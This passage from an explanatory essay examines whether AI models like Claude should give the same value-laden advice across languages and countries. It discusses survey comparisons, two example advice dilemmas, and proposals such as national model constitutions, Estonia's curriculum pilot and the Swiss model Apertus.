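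Pourdavood reports that on 31 of 47 questions, Claude's position lay outside the range of all 90 countries surveyed. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because it compares a single respondent with national averages. Claude rated the acceptability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10, which is above the highest national average of 9.02, but so is the rating of anyone who answers 10. A question about having drug addicts as neighbours allowed only the answers 1 and 2, and the national averages ran from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would have put Claude outside the range.

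The study also can't show that the constitution caused Claude's profile, as Pourdavood acknowledges. It had no comparison model trained without a constitution, and the ten models Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested leaned similarly, though most came from other companies. The training text or post-training in general could explain the profile. An earlier constitution did mention other cultures. Two of its principles, listed in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), were to avoid offending people from non-Western traditions or from less wealthy societies. Such principles may affect an answer's politeness more than its position.

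All of Pourdavood's prompts were in English, and one sentence about a country is a weak hint. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that Claude's advice on divisive questions resembles Northern European opinion and that mentioning a country barely changes it.

### Two requests for advice

One of Pourdavood's dilemmas comes from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just said that he is gay. The parent's own parents want the son to be told that this is wrong, while the parent's wife wants to support him.

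Piper thinks an assistant should encourage the parent to support the son, whatever language the parent uses. In a country that imprisons gay people, the same concern for the son would also mean warning the parent about who else finds out. An assistant can therefore have the same values everywhere and still adapt its advice to the country, provided it knows where the family lives. It can't tell this from the language alone, since an Arabic-speaking parent could be in Cairo or Stockholm.

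Repeating what most speakers of the language think would be a crude way for an assistant to adapt. It wouldn't help this parent, because the family is already divided, and the son and his mother belong to the culture as much as the grandparents do. There may not even be a figure for what most speakers think, since the World Values Survey didn't ask its question about homosexuality in Egypt. An assistant that adapted more carefully would help the parent answer the grandparents in terms they respect, such as a family's duty to its children. A thoughtful defender of uniform values would want something similar.

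OpenAI's middle view would allow a gentler or more formal tone but require the same facts about homosexuality and the same information about the son's safety. This doesn't settle the main question, because "support your son" is advice rather than a fact or a tone. To settle it, a developer would have to decide that protection extends to people affected by the advice, regardless of local norms.

The business plan that assumes sales will double every year is an easier case. Whether the forecast is realistic doesn't depend on the language of the conversation, so under all three positions, Claude should point out the weakness. The positions differ on how Claude should word the criticism. Even if Claude's values should be the same in every language, using identical wording could fail to express them. If Hindi speakers expect praise before criticism, a blunt reply might seem contemptuous to them,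 while a Russian reader might take the same words as ordinary feedback.

A better standard is whether Hindi and Russian readers understand the risk the same way. Anthropic could test this by showing matched replies to speakers of each language and asking them how likely the plan is to succeed. If the Hindi readers were consistently more optimistic, Claude's warmth would be making their estimates less accurate. Anthropic would have little reason to make the replies sound alike if both groups gave the same estimate.

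### Who should decide?

At present the companies decide, sometimes reluctantly. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But an assistant has to respond to the parent somehow, and whoever trains it influences the response.

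One alternative is to ask the public. Pourdavood describes an experiment in which about 1,000 people in the United States contributed principles through an online platform. A model trained on those principles showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the developers' own. But the experiment can't show what people elsewhere would have written.

Beltoft and colleagues propose that countries write constitutions for their own models, with Denmark as their example. Citizens would suggest changes, a committee would debate them, and each clause would have one of three labels:

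- Settled clauses have no serious opposition. Human rights belong here from the start.
- Contested clauses record a main version and at least one minority version, with equal standing in the document.
- Underdetermined clauses leave a question open until the model is in use, for example when two countries' laws conflict.

A disagreement counts as contested only if it persists after informed debate, divides groups and not just individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The assistant could then present several views, use the main version by default or refer the question to a person. This approach seems well suited to questions about duties to ageing parents. For the parent with a gay son, the response would depend largely on whether the committee treated the son's equality as a human right, and therefore as not open to local disagreement.

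The proposal has been tested only in simulation, where the constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the committee acted in good faith. Real committees may not meet that condition, and a government that scripts its newspapers could choose the committee too. Denmark is an unusually easy case because it is a democracy with one main language that is spoken in few other places. Arabic is used in many countries, so no single committee could speak for everyone who writes in it.

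OpenAI has taken a smaller step in Estonia, where it is piloting a version of ChatGPT that follows the local school curriculum but is still subject to the company's rules.

The Swiss model Apertus goes further, because its developers trained it to answer contested questions according to a written Swiss charter. It is more a national model than the work of a language community, although its Romansh training examples probably help it serve the very small community of Romansh speakers better than most commercial models do. It still isn't fully independent of American defaults, because its developers used a scoring program based on Meta's Llama 3.1 to train it.
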